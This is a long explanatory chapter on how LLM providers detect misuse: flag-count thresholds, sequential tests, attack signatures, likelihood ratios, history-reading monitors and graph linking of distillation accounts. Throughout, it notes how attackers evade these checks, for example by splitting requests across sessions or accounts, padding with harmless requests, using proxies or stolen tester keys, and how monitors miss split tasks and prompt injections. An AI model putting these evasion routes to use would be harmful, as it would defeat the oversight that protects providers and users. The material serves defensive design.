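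A score can also rise with use more subtly. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes a defence against illicit distillation. When a request's suspicion score exceeds 0.6, the service adds a phrase to its answer that steers the suspected copier toward useless facts. The score starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.15 if the request has at least eight tokens, by up to 0.15 for words such as "explain", and by up to 0.35 as the session goes on. If the service assumes that an attacker can make 1,000 requests, any question of eight tokens or more crosses the threshold after about 357 requests in a session, whatever its subject. A student revising for an exam might send that many. Dai and Dong acknowledge that an attacker can delay crossing the threshold by splitting the work into several sessions.

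Their design also requires that the chance of giving a misleading response to a randomly chosen benign request be negligibly small. Because this limit applies to each request, heavy users can still encounter many errors. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a business that sends 100,000 requests a day would get ten misleading responses a day on average.

Using rates solves the heavy user's problem, since 100 flags in 100,000 requests is 0.1%, the same as for everyone else. Jung and colleagues similarly found that the percentage of failed connections clearly separated port scanners from other visitors, while the number of failures did not, because most visitors failed either almost always or almost never.

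Rates are unreliable for short histories, though. One flag in four requests is a rate of 25%, so the provider has to set a minimum amount of activity. A rule that requires at least three flags and a rate of at least 10% would still raise alerts on all 755 specialists in the table, because three flags in 20 requests is 15%. Over 200 requests, or ten days, only about 27 of the 10,000 specialists would have a rate of 10% or more. An attacker who adds 150 harmless requests to the usual 50 can evade this rule, because the same 15 flags then make a rate of 7.5%.

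The service can also compare each user's flags with that user's own past. The heavy business normally collects about 100 flags a day, give or take ten. A thief who used its key to send 100 hostile requests would add about 30 flags and probably trigger an alert, while one who sent 50 would add only 15 and probably would not. A personal baseline also avoids false alerts on specialists, because their normal rate already includes their false flags.

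A new account has no baseline of past activity, and an account that an attacker has used from the start has one built from the attacker's activity. Axelsson noted that an attacker may also gradually teach a system that relies on such baselines to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. Innocent users' behavior changes too, so an accountant who moves into computer security may suddenly get 50 times as many flags. A provider can limit these problems by also comparing each user with similar customers and by leaving periods of suspected misuse out of the baseline.

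### A test that weighs each request

With a fixed count, the provider must also decide in advance how much activity to examine. Wald (1945) developed an alternative in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that reconsiders the evidence after every observation and stops when the evidence is strong enough. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, this considerably reduces the average number of observations. Jung and colleagues applied Wald's method to port scans and could usually identify a scanner after four or five connection attempts.

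The test compares two explanations of a user's requests, that the user is an attacker or that the user is ordinary. In the invented service, an attacker's request has a 30% chance of a flag and an ordinary user's has a 0.1% chance. A flag is 300 times as likely from an attacker, so each flag adds the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(0.30/0.001) = 5.7, to the user's score. A request without a flag is slightly more likely from an ordinary user, so it lowers the score by 0.36, because ln(0.70/0.999) = −0.36. The score starts at zero, and the test ends when it reaches an upper or a lower limit.

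The limits depend on the error rates that the provider will tolerate. If α is the acceptable chance of an alert on an ordinary user and β is the desired chance of catching an attacker, the upper limit is ln(β/α) and the lower limit is ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)). For example, if the provider chooses α = 0.0001, to match the base rate, and β = 0.99, the upper limit is 9.2 and the lower limit is −4.6.

Two flags in a row bring the score to 11.4 and raise an alert. Two flags are still enough if up to six unflagged requests come before the second, but with seven, an alert requires a third flag. A user whose first 13 requests get no flags falls below −4.6, and the test ends with the user classed as ordinary. An attacker reaches the upper limit after about seven requests on average, compared with ten under the three-flag rule. About 30 ordinary users in a million would trigger a false alert in one test.

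A service can't stop watching someone after 13 harmless requests, because an attacker could send those first. One solution is to keep the test running and never let the score fall below zero, so that harmless requests can't offset later flags. With the same upper limit, this version would raise about 140 alerts a day among a million ordinary users. The error rate that the provider chose for one test no longer applies, because each further request gives an innocent user's score another chance to reach the limit.

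*SciArena* (2025), a platform on which people rate LLM answers to scientific questions, corrects for repeated checks when it searches for anomalous raters. It calculates how unusual each rating is compared with past ones, combines the results and tests the total at five randomly chosen points, allowing a fifth of the overall error rate at each. An LLM service could apply the same method to classifier scores without having to guess how attackers behave, but the method could also flag legitimate specialists, because their use is unusual too.

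Wald's test can also raise too many false alerts on specialists. If the test compares attackers only with ordinary users, a specialist's flag still adds 5.7. If 5% of specialists' requests are flagged, about one specialist in five would eventually reach the upper limit before the lower one. The provider would get about 2,100 false alerts among its 10,000 specialists, although it asked for a rate of one in 10,000.

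Comparing the attacker with a specialist instead fixes this. A flag then adds only ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.8, because an attacker's request is only six times as likely to be flagged as a specialist's, and an unflagged request subtracts 0.31. Five flags in a row add up to 9.0, just under the limit, so an alert takes at least six. At most about one specialist in 10,000 would trigger a false alert. However, an attacker can now make about 30 requests before an alert, instead of seven.

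A provider must identify the specialists before it can use this more lenient test. If it relies on users' own claims, attackers will claim to be specialists and gain roughly 23 extra requests each. Verification through a trusted-access programme makes the claim harder to fake, but excludes specialists who have not applied or do not qualify.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of a flag is the same for every request and doesn't depend on earlier requests. Jung and colleagues point out that a scanner could defeat this test by alternating between active and inactive addresses, so that the score moves up and down without reaching either limit. An attacker could do the same in the invented service, where 16 harmless requests cancel one flag. When an innocent user's false flags come in runs, as the novelist's do, they can raise an alert because the test treats each one as fresh evidence.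 *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applies the method to how quickly a machine makes new connections, so the method might also help detect sudden bursts of requests.

### Trying a rule on old logs and in silence

All these figures depend on flag rates that a real provider has to estimate. The provider can run a proposed rule on past logs with several thresholds and see which users would have triggered an alert at each. It should then test the chosen threshold on logs from other days, because the threshold may suit only the days used to choose it. Jung and colleagues designed their detector with six day-long logs and evaluated it on two more.

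Old logs rarely show who was an attacker. If the provider's list of known attackers contains only people whom its previous rule caught, a new rule can look worse when it finds other attackers. Jung and colleagues had only limited records of which machines were hostile, so they classified many of the others by how often their connections failed. Their detector used the same property, and they call their argument "nearly circular". A provider can reduce the problem by having people review a sample of the new rule's alerts without telling them what the old rule found.

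The next step is silent mode, in which the rule runs on live traffic and records its alerts, but the alerts have no effect on users. The existing rules stay in force so that the service can still respond to attacks. The trial can reveal changes in usage that the old logs don't show. For example, when a software company announces a serious flaw, thousands of administrators may ask about it on the same day, and many of them may get several flags. The trial should be long enough to include some busy days for specialists, as well as ordinary weekends.

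Reviewers can estimate a rule's precision without reading every silent alert. If they check 100 at random and find 12 attackers, the precision is probably between about 6% and 18%. They should also record what the innocent users were doing, since 60 false alerts from one profession would call for a different correction than 60 with unrelated causes.

Missed attackers are much harder to count. In the example, about eight out of 100 careful attackers have exactly two flags in a day, but so do about 2,070 innocent users. A reviewer who read 200 histories with exactly two flags would expect to find fewer than one attacker. The provider can supplement the sample with test accounts that its staff use to imitate known attacks, though staff may not behave as real attackers do.

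### How many alerts reviewers can read

With specialists included, the three-flag rule produces about 856 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 143 hours, or a full day's work for about 18 people. Reviewers spend about 126 of those hours on innocent users.

The reviewers may also become less careful. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people would no longer trust an alarm that was wrong half the time. Under the three-flag rule, 88% of alerts are false. A tired reviewer could dismiss a real attacker as another toxicologist, or approve an alert on a toxicologist because reading the whole history takes too long.

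Suppose the provider has only 30 hours of review time a day, enough for 180 alerts. Of the thresholds in the table, only a threshold of six flags keeps alerts within that limit, and it finds 38 out of 100 careful attackers. The provider could instead keep the threshold at three and have reviewers start with the users who have the most flags. The first 180 alerts would then include about 68 of the careful attackers. But reviewers would also look into the activity of about 112 innocent users each day, compared with about three under the six-flag threshold.

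## Recognising a combined attack in one account's history

A busy toxicologist and a careful attacker may each collect six flags in a day, so counting flags does not separate them, but the rest of their histories may differ. The attacker might log in from a new country, or reword a refused request until the model answers and then use that wording thousands of times. A provider that knows how such an attack unfolds can describe it as an attack signature, which is a pattern of events with their order and time window. The 24-hour rule that account A-4417 triggered is a simple example.

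### What goes into a signature

*Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* is a rule from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. It is written for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. The rule selects requests that took more than 30 seconds to answer, on the theory that elaborate jailbreak prompts take a model longer to process. It groups these requests by network address and ten-minute period, and matches any group of more than 170 requests. The last line is a filter, empty by default, where a company can list results to ignore.

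Splunk warns that complex questions, long documents, batch jobs and slow computers can all match the rule. Batch jobs are probably the most common of these because of the threshold. To produce 171 answers of more than 30 seconds each in ten minutes, a server must handle about nine requests at once. A company summarising its archive might do that, but someone typing jailbreaks by hand never would. Every match is rated critical, because that rating requires more than 50 slow requests in a block and a match already has more than 170. Splunk labels the rule experimental, leaves it switched off by default and lists its tests as failing.

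Order does not affect this rule, which counts only one kind of event, but it can matter a great deal in a combined attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a user of a corporate travel assistant who asks for a hypothetical phishing email, supposedly for security testing, gets several refusals and gradually steers the model into writing harmful text. Three refusals followed by an answer suggest that the user got round the safeguards, whereas the reverse order may only mean that an ordinary conversation strayed into a forbidden topic and the user gave up.

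### A signature for testing followed by mass use

In a case Anthropic reported in September 2026, a lab sent Claude over twelve thousand varied test requests, then made mass use of what had worked. A signature can detect this pattern without listing the techniques. The example below uses invented thresholds.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Testing | At least 200 requests in 24 hours that seek the same forbidden thing in different wordings, with at least 90% rejected |
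| Success | At least one of those wordings gets the forbidden answer |
| Mass use | At least 1,000 requests in 24 hours that apply a successful wording to different questions |
| Order and window | Testing, then success, then mass use, all within 30 days |
| Grouping | By account |
| Exclusions | The provider's own test accounts, and outside researchers with permission to test this safeguard |

In a combined attack, an account first tests many wordings of requests that share the same aim. It then moves to mass use, sending different questions with the same wording around each one. Anthropic found the same fixed prompt in every request of the largest campaign it has measured, which it attributes to Alibaba.

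Many legitimate developers work in the same order. Suppose a clinic's developer is building a tool that writes medicine leaflets, and the model keeps refusing. The developer might try 300 wordings, choose the best and put it into a product that sends 50,000 requests a day. This history has the same testing, rejections, success and mass use as an attack, and differs only in its aim. The rule therefore has to specify the forbidden aim of extracting the model's hidden reasoning. If it counted rejections of any kind, it would flag the clinic too.

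Requiring the events to occur in the right order reduces false alarms caused by coincidence. If an innocent account happened to show all three kinds of event for unrelated reasons, only one of the six possible orders would match. The requirement doesn't prevent a false alarm for the clinic, whose events come in that order for a good reason.

Exclusions protect legitimate testers, but someone who steals an excluded researcher's key can test jailbreaks without matching the signature. The provider can reduce this risk by limiting each exclusion to one kind of test and to the dates of the project.

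The thresholds can also miss an attack spread across many accounts. Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The average was fewer than 860 per account, so the typical account would not have reached 1,000. Lowering the threshold to 500 would catch it but also flag more small businesses. The lab could also test on one account and do the rest on others, and the provider would then have to link the accounts before the signature could match. Even when detection works, the attacker already has 1,000 answers by the time the alert arrives.

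### Adding points instead of raising an alert

Risk-based alerting is one way for a provider to use the testing stage as evidence before the mass use starts, without sending every persistent developer to a reviewer. Each detection adds points to a user or machine, and a separate rule raises an alert when the total reaches a limit. Splunk set up its Ollama rule this way, so by default a match adds 20 points to the network address that sent the requests and raises no alert.

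For example, a system might send an account to a reviewer when its score reaches 100 points. The testing stage of the signature might add 40 points, the success 30 and a login from a new country 30. An account with all three would reach a reviewer before the mass use began. An account with only the first two would have 70 points, so it would not be sent for review and its owner would notice nothing.

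What the points are assigned to matters as much as how many are assigned. Splunk's rule assigns them to an IP address, which a whole office may share. If five colleagues each add 20 points by running one large batch job in the same period, their shared address reaches 100.

One activity can also add points repeatedly. Splunk's rule runs every hour and examines six ten-minute blocks. If each matching block adds 20 points, an hour-long batch job that matches in all six adds 120, enough to trigger an alert under the example limit without any other evidence. A provider can prevent this by capping the points that one detection can add in a day.

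### How evidence multiplies

Points are more useful if the provider bases them on how much each signal should change its opinion. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the share of attackers who show a signal divided by the share of innocent users who do. When signals are independent of each other, their ratios multiply the odds that the user is an attacker:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃.

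The following invented figures are for one day.

| Signal | Attackers | Innocent users | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords a refused request until the model answers | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Sends a burst of near-identical requests | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Logs in from a new country | 20% | 5% | 4 |

If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, the odds that a given user is an attacker start at 1 to 9,999. Seeing all three signals multiplies those odds by 10 × 5 × 4 = 200, which makes them 200 to 9,999, or a chance of about 2%. On a service with a million users and 100 attackers, about four attackers and 200 innocent users would show all three signals in a day.

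Even the 2% estimate is too high if two of the signals measure the same behaviour. Someone who keeps rewording a refused request will usually send a burst of near-identical requests. If this always happens, the burst adds no information, and the provider has to drop the factor of 5. The odds are then 40 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.4%. Eight attackers and 2,000 innocent users would show all three signals, whereas a provider that kept the factor of 5 would have expected only 200 innocent users.

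The provider can check for this error in the log. If rewording and bursts were independent among innocent users, 4% × 10% = 0.4% of them would show both. If the actual figure is close to 4%, the two signals are nearly the same. If they overlap only partly, the provider should calculate the ratio for the second signal among users who already show the first. For example, if bursts occur in 90% of attackers who reword and 60% of innocent users who reword, a burst multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5, and the chance of an attack is about 0.6%. Two classifiers that read the same text can also overlap, as can a flag and a refusal of the same request, such as those in line 4 of account A-4417's log.

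Wald's test adds the logarithms of these likelihood ratios, and a points system gives the right answer if its points are proportional to those logarithms. With natural logarithms, the three signals are worth 2.3, 1.6 and 1.4 points, for a total of 5.3. The total must reach 9.2 for an even chance that the user is an attacker, so the provider would need further independent evidence that multiplies the odds by about 50.

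Some evidence favours the user. A business account with three years of paid invoices might be ten times rarer among attackers than among innocent users. That ratio of 0.1 would lower the 2% to 0.2%. A system that only adds points can't take this into account, so it treats a long-standing customer like a new one. But if the provider suspects a stolen key, it should be careful with such evidence, because the good history belongs to the key's owner.

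Specialists need their own ratios, as they did for flags. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, reword refused requests and travel to clients. If 32% of them successfully reword a refused request on a given day and 16% log in from a new country, each signal has a ratio of only 1.25. Together, the two signals multiply the odds of an attack by about 1.6 for a penetration tester, compared with 40 for an average user.

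### Recording what a user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes tracking which components of known attacks each user has obtained across sessions. Experts first list the components of each attack. For a phishing kit, these include a page that collects passwords and code that sends email. After each session, the system marks the components the user has obtained, based on the model's answers and the results of tool calls. It ignores the user's stated purpose, because an attacker can easily invent a harmless one. Marks are permanent, and obtaining the same component again changes nothing. When a user has obtained a chosen fraction of the components on any attack's list, the system flags the user, and a reviewer can see which components the user has.

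Isak and Dressman argue that a single harm score for each user is unsuitable for detecting attacks spread over many sessions. A login page becomes suspicious only alongside certain other pieces of an attack, which the user may obtain weeks later. A system that scores each session and then discards the content has to judge the page before those pieces exist. In their experiments, a detector that kept a compressed history became worse at recognising attackers when harmless sessions diluted the attack or when the attacker flooded the history with duplicates.

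The researchers also measured how much an attacker gains from using separate sessions by running 1,080 attacks on nine models, using two harmful tasks that experts had split into pieces. An attack counted as a success if it produced at least half of what the full task required. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the pieces were sent in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each piece was sent to a fresh session. Two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not meaningfully more vulnerable to the split attacks.

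If a system keeps a permanent record of which attack components each account has obtained, it can end up flagging innocent users. Web developers, for example, routinely write login pages and email code, which can also be parts of an attack. Suppose an attack has five components, the system flags any account that has obtained three, and a developer has a 10% chance of obtaining each one in any month. Fewer than 1% of such developers would be flagged after one month, but 86% would be after a year. If the system deleted each record after three months, about 13% would be flagged at any one time, but an attacker could then avoid being flagged by spreading their requests over a longer period.

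### What made some banned accounts more dangerous

A provider with more suspect accounts than reviewers also has to decide which accounts could do the most damage. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for signs of that potential in Anthropic's 832 well-documented account bans for cyber misuse. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts.

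The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This public catalogue groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Guru and colleagues then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. It adds up three parts: the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts because they wanted to find the cases that deserve attention. Traditional risk formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the result zero. That suits predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if one of the three is missing. Guru and colleagues give the example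 of a novice who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a working exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give this dangerous case a score of zero because the novice has no harmful intent. Someone who has built working malware but has no known victim would also score zero.

This is compatible with multiplying likelihood ratios, which is a way to estimate whether a user is an attacker, whereas ARiES ranks how concerning a case is. A missing signal usually has a likelihood ratio only a little below 1, so it doesn't cancel the other signals. The novice's ARiES score could justify a better safeguard or a conversation with the user, but it would be a poor reason for a ban.

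The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in risk. The median account used 16 techniques. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. A model can evidently supply much of the variety that once required expertise. A signature that adds points for each new technique would therefore be a poor way to find the most dangerous attackers.

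The kind of technique was more informative. Using a model inside a victim's network was a better sign of danger than using it to prepare an attack. The best marker was lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network the attacker has already broken into. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Malware development was far more common, with 560 accounts, but Guru and colleagues found that the most widespread activities occurred about equally often among the highest-risk and lowest-risk actors.

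Anthropic's highest-scoring case, a state-sponsored espionage group it calls GTG-1002, scored 100 although it used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many, and several low-risk actors used more. GTG-1002 differed in the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage of an intrusion after another, choosing each next step with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automation. It might appear in a log as long runs of tool calls in which each result leads to the next call and no person intervenes, but a legitimate coding agent working overnight also produces long runs of tool calls.

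The study included only banned accounts, which limits its use for detection. Some techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as among all the banned accounts, but the study does not show how much more common they are among attackers than among ordinary users. These techniques include logging in to remote machines and archiving collected data, which system administrators do every day. The study also omits attackers whom Anthropic missed, and the accounts with enough detail to analyse may have been busier or more careless than the rest.

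Anthropic also scored its own cases. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights, so the formula may explain part of the link between lateral movement and high scores. They report that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, and acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

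### Monitors that read the whole history

If a language model can read a user's history and notice how the steps connect, nobody has to define the attack in advance. Hierarchical summarisation condenses the history before a model judges it, while other monitors give the model the original messages. But giving a model more text is not enough. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a model that read every incoming prompt in order in a single call. It was roughly half as good at catching attacks visible only across sessions as it was at catching attacks diluted with other messages. The performance of a monitor that judged sessions separately fell by about as much.

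*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes first searching the history for earlier requests that might serve the same hidden goal, even if they are about different subjects. A classifier then judges only those requests. An attacker could still avoid detection by adding unrelated requests or using several accounts. The provider would also have to store and search everyone's past requests, including those of people who have done nothing suspicious.

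*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, has the most detailed comparison of such monitors. It contains about 6,200 invented transcripts of agents at work. In one part, a user splits a harmful task into steps, and the researchers compare these transcripts with those of harmless multi-step tasks. In the other, a tool returns a document containing a prompt injection, which the agent obeys in the harmful transcripts and ignores in the harmless ones.

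The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most monitors rated the conversation from 1 to 10 as it progressed, and the researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of harmless transcripts were flagged. The table gives results for four monitors that used Google's Gemma 4 model.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split-up tasks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
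| The whole conversation | The intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Quotes that a model picks from the conversation | How suspicious the quotes are | 93.2% | 99.5% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped with split-up tasks. The monitor that judged intent failed on injections because the malicious text was present in every transcript, whether or not the agent obeyed it. Even at its strictest setting, this monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. In a real service, those would be conversations where a user opened a document containing an injection and the agent correctly ignored it.

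Because catching an attack is most useful before it succeeds, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also measured whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. For split-up tasks, the best of the four monitors did this in only 49.5% of cases, even at the threshold that gave it the best timing. Most of its other flags were too early. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. Early flags give a provider more time to stop an attack, but at that stage an attacker may look the same as someone preparing a staff training exercise.

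The researchers also tested the monitors on copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies because of earlier messages. The monitor that judged intent flagged at least 82% with nearly every model the researchers tried, and usually gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or more. These flags count as false alarms in the benchmark because the agent did no harm. A provider investigating the user might disagree, since the user did make the harmful request. But models also refuse novelists and toxicologists by mistake, and a monitor that treats a refusal as proof of bad intent would count those mistakes against the users.

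A false-alarm rate of 10% would be unworkable for raising alerts. If every user of the million-user service had one conversation a day, the monitor that judges the agent's latest action would flag about 94 of the 100 attackers and up to 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be right. A stricter limit was often impossible to meet. For the three Gemma monitors in the table that read the conversation directly, the researchers looked for thresholds that would flag at most 2% of harmless transcripts. Five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type had no such threshold, because the monitors gave too many harmless transcripts their highest scores.

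The monitor may perform worse in real use than on the benchmark. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' new messages and tool results, and the researchers warn that good benchmark results don't guarantee that the monitor will catch an attacker who deliberately tries to evade it. The transcripts of split-up tasks also average only about 30 messages, while an account's history can run to thousands. A monitor that rereads the conversation after every new message reads a total of 465 messages over a 30-message conversation, and the total grows roughly with the square of the length. A provider would probably have to reserve this method for users already flagged by checks that need less computation.

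The monitor's flag can still be one signal among several. The monitor catches 94.3% of split-up tasks and flags at most 10% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 9.4. With a base rate of one in 10,000, the flag alone raises the chance of an attack to about 0.1%, and adding a login from a new country raises it to about 0.4%. The provider shouldn't then multiply the odds by 10 for rewording and by 5 for a burst of similar requests, because the flag is already based on those messages.

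## Linking accounts that belong to one operation

A monitor that reads one account's whole history can still miss an operation spread over thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI ran such an operation in 2026 by relaying its own customers' requests to Claude. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Over one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, compared with 20 for an ordinary user of the invented service in the earlier examples.

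### How little each account does

A volume limit low enough to catch these accounts would also catch nearly every customer. Counting flags per account works little better. Suppose each of the 5,380 accounts sends six requests a day and the classifier flags 1% of them, ten times the rate for ordinary users. A rule that requires three flags in a day would raise an alert on about one account in the whole ten days. If the provider knew which accounts to group together, it would easily notice that they collect about 320 flags a day, compared with about 32 for the same number of ordinary requests.

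Anthropic has given figures for several such campaigns. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a June 2026 letter in which Anthropic gave one set of figures to two US senators. The letter and Anthropic's September report cover overlapping periods, so adding their figures could count some requests twice.

| Campaign | Source | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
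|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay | Anthropic, September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | Under 6 |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | Music Business Worldwide | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Anthropic, September | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |

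The averages for longer periods are calculated as if every account was active throughout. If a typical Moonshot account was active on only one of the ten days, it sent about 56 requests that day, which is still fewer than many legitimate developers send.

All of these figures depend on Anthropic's attributions. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's AI. In these remarks, he did not address whether the accounts belonged to one operation.

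The NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. This adds some support to the earlier accusations, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the US AI companies.

OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a Russian-speaking malware developer had signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one improvement to his code, and then abandoned it. Such an account has too little history for a personal baseline to work, and a signature that spans 30 days will never match it.

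Anthropic also found throwaway organisations behind a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, the operators used Claude to write as more than 4,700 invented people in chats with at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

### Turning shared details into a graph

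To find these operations, a provider can look for details that accounts share. It treats each account as a point in a graph and draws a line, called an edge, between any two accounts that share a detail. Accounts connected by edges, directly or through other accounts, form a group. Reviewers can examine the group's activity as if it came from one user.

| Shared detail | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
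|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One person pays for all the accounts | A family, or a firm buying accounts for its staff |
| Network address or server | The requests leave from the same machines | A university or a mobile network |
| Timing | One program divides a queue of work among the accounts | Scheduled jobs that all start on the hour |
| Prompt template | One program writes the requests | A popular app, or an example copied from a tutorial |

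A prompt template is fixed text into which a program inserts different material each time. The provider can find templates by removing the parts of prompts that vary, such as pasted data, and comparing the remaining text.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives examples of all four kinds of link. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, which generated the fewest exchanges (over 150,000), had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic thought the operators were spreading the load across accounts to get more work done and avoid detection.

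Similar prompts also linked the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any consultant might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Moonshot was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic identified it by matching request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Identifying who runs a group of accounts is called attribution, and it goes further than linking, which shows only that the accounts belong together. A provider can link accounts correctly and still attribute them to the wrong operator,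 especially if some of the metadata comes from the sender's own software and can be faked. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, but its post does not include the records outsiders would need to check its claims.

In MiniMax's case, Anthropic compared the activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Legitimate developers also rush to try new models, so a switch like this is useful mainly to support stronger evidence that accounts are linked.

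### How much a shared detail proves

A shared payment card is strong evidence that two accounts belong to one operation only if few innocent people share cards. Suppose a service has a million accounts, which form about 500 billion pairs, and one innocent pair in ten million shares a card. That makes 50,000 innocent pairs, mostly relatives and colleagues. An operation with 5,000 accounts contains about 12.5 million pairs. If 20% of those share a card, that adds 2.5 million pairs, so about 98% of all pairs that share a card belong to the operation.

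An operation with 50 accounts has 1,225 pairs of accounts. If 20% of them share a card, the operation accounts for 245 of the more than 50,000 pairs that share one, or less than 1%. A small operation is therefore much harder to tell apart from families than a large one, even though the operators behave the same way.

Mistakes also spread through a graph. If one edge joins A to B and another joins B to C, then A and C are in the same group even if they have nothing in common. Suppose the template comparison wrongly matches two pairs in every million among a million accounts. Each account then has two false links on average, which is enough to put about 80% of accounts into a single group if the links are random. With a quarter as many errors, an account would be in a group of two on average. A small increase in the error rate can therefore connect most accounts and make the graph useless.

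Requiring two kinds of link between accounts greatly reduces false matches. If templates and timing each wrongly match one pair in a million, and the errors are independent, fewer than one pair on the whole service would match on both by chance. The errors are not fully independent, however, because colleagues who run the same scheduled program will match on both for an innocent reason.

The provider can also ignore any value that too many accounts share, such as the address of a mobile network. This helps avoid linking unrelated users to an attack, but attackers can use the same shared values to avoid being linked. In the Alibaba campaign, one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections. These measures remove the easiest links between accounts, and a residential proxy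 can also create a false link if someone in the household uses Claude too.

Once the provider has linked accounts into a group, it can add up their flags, but it needs to allow for the group's size, as it allows for a single user's heavy use. Otherwise, 5,000 students on one university network could look like an attacker.

Reviewers also need to see the links between the accounts. They can remove one card or address from the graph and check whether the remaining links still connect the group. If they don't, a single coincidence may have created it. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the accounts in the group, just as they read a random sample when reviewing a report on a single user.

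### Splitting one operation and merging several

If the provider fails to link two parts of an operation, it may shut down one and leave the other running. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. A sudden rise in traffic on one set of accounts just after a ban on another suggests a common operator, which can help the provider link the two. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe campaigns that switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

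Linking too many accounts to one operation implicates customers who had no part in it. According to Anthropic, some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies often use the same proxy services. These services resell access to people and companies that the provider does not serve directly. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

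Suppose a reseller spreads requests from 1,000 customers at random over 200 accounts. If one customer is distilling the model and sends 90% of the traffic, about 90% of the requests on every account will be distillation. The graph will correctly link all 200 accounts, and every account will appear to be used for distillation. The provider can still justify closing the accounts if the reseller opened them with false identities, but it would have no grounds for treating the other 999 customers as if they had copied the model.

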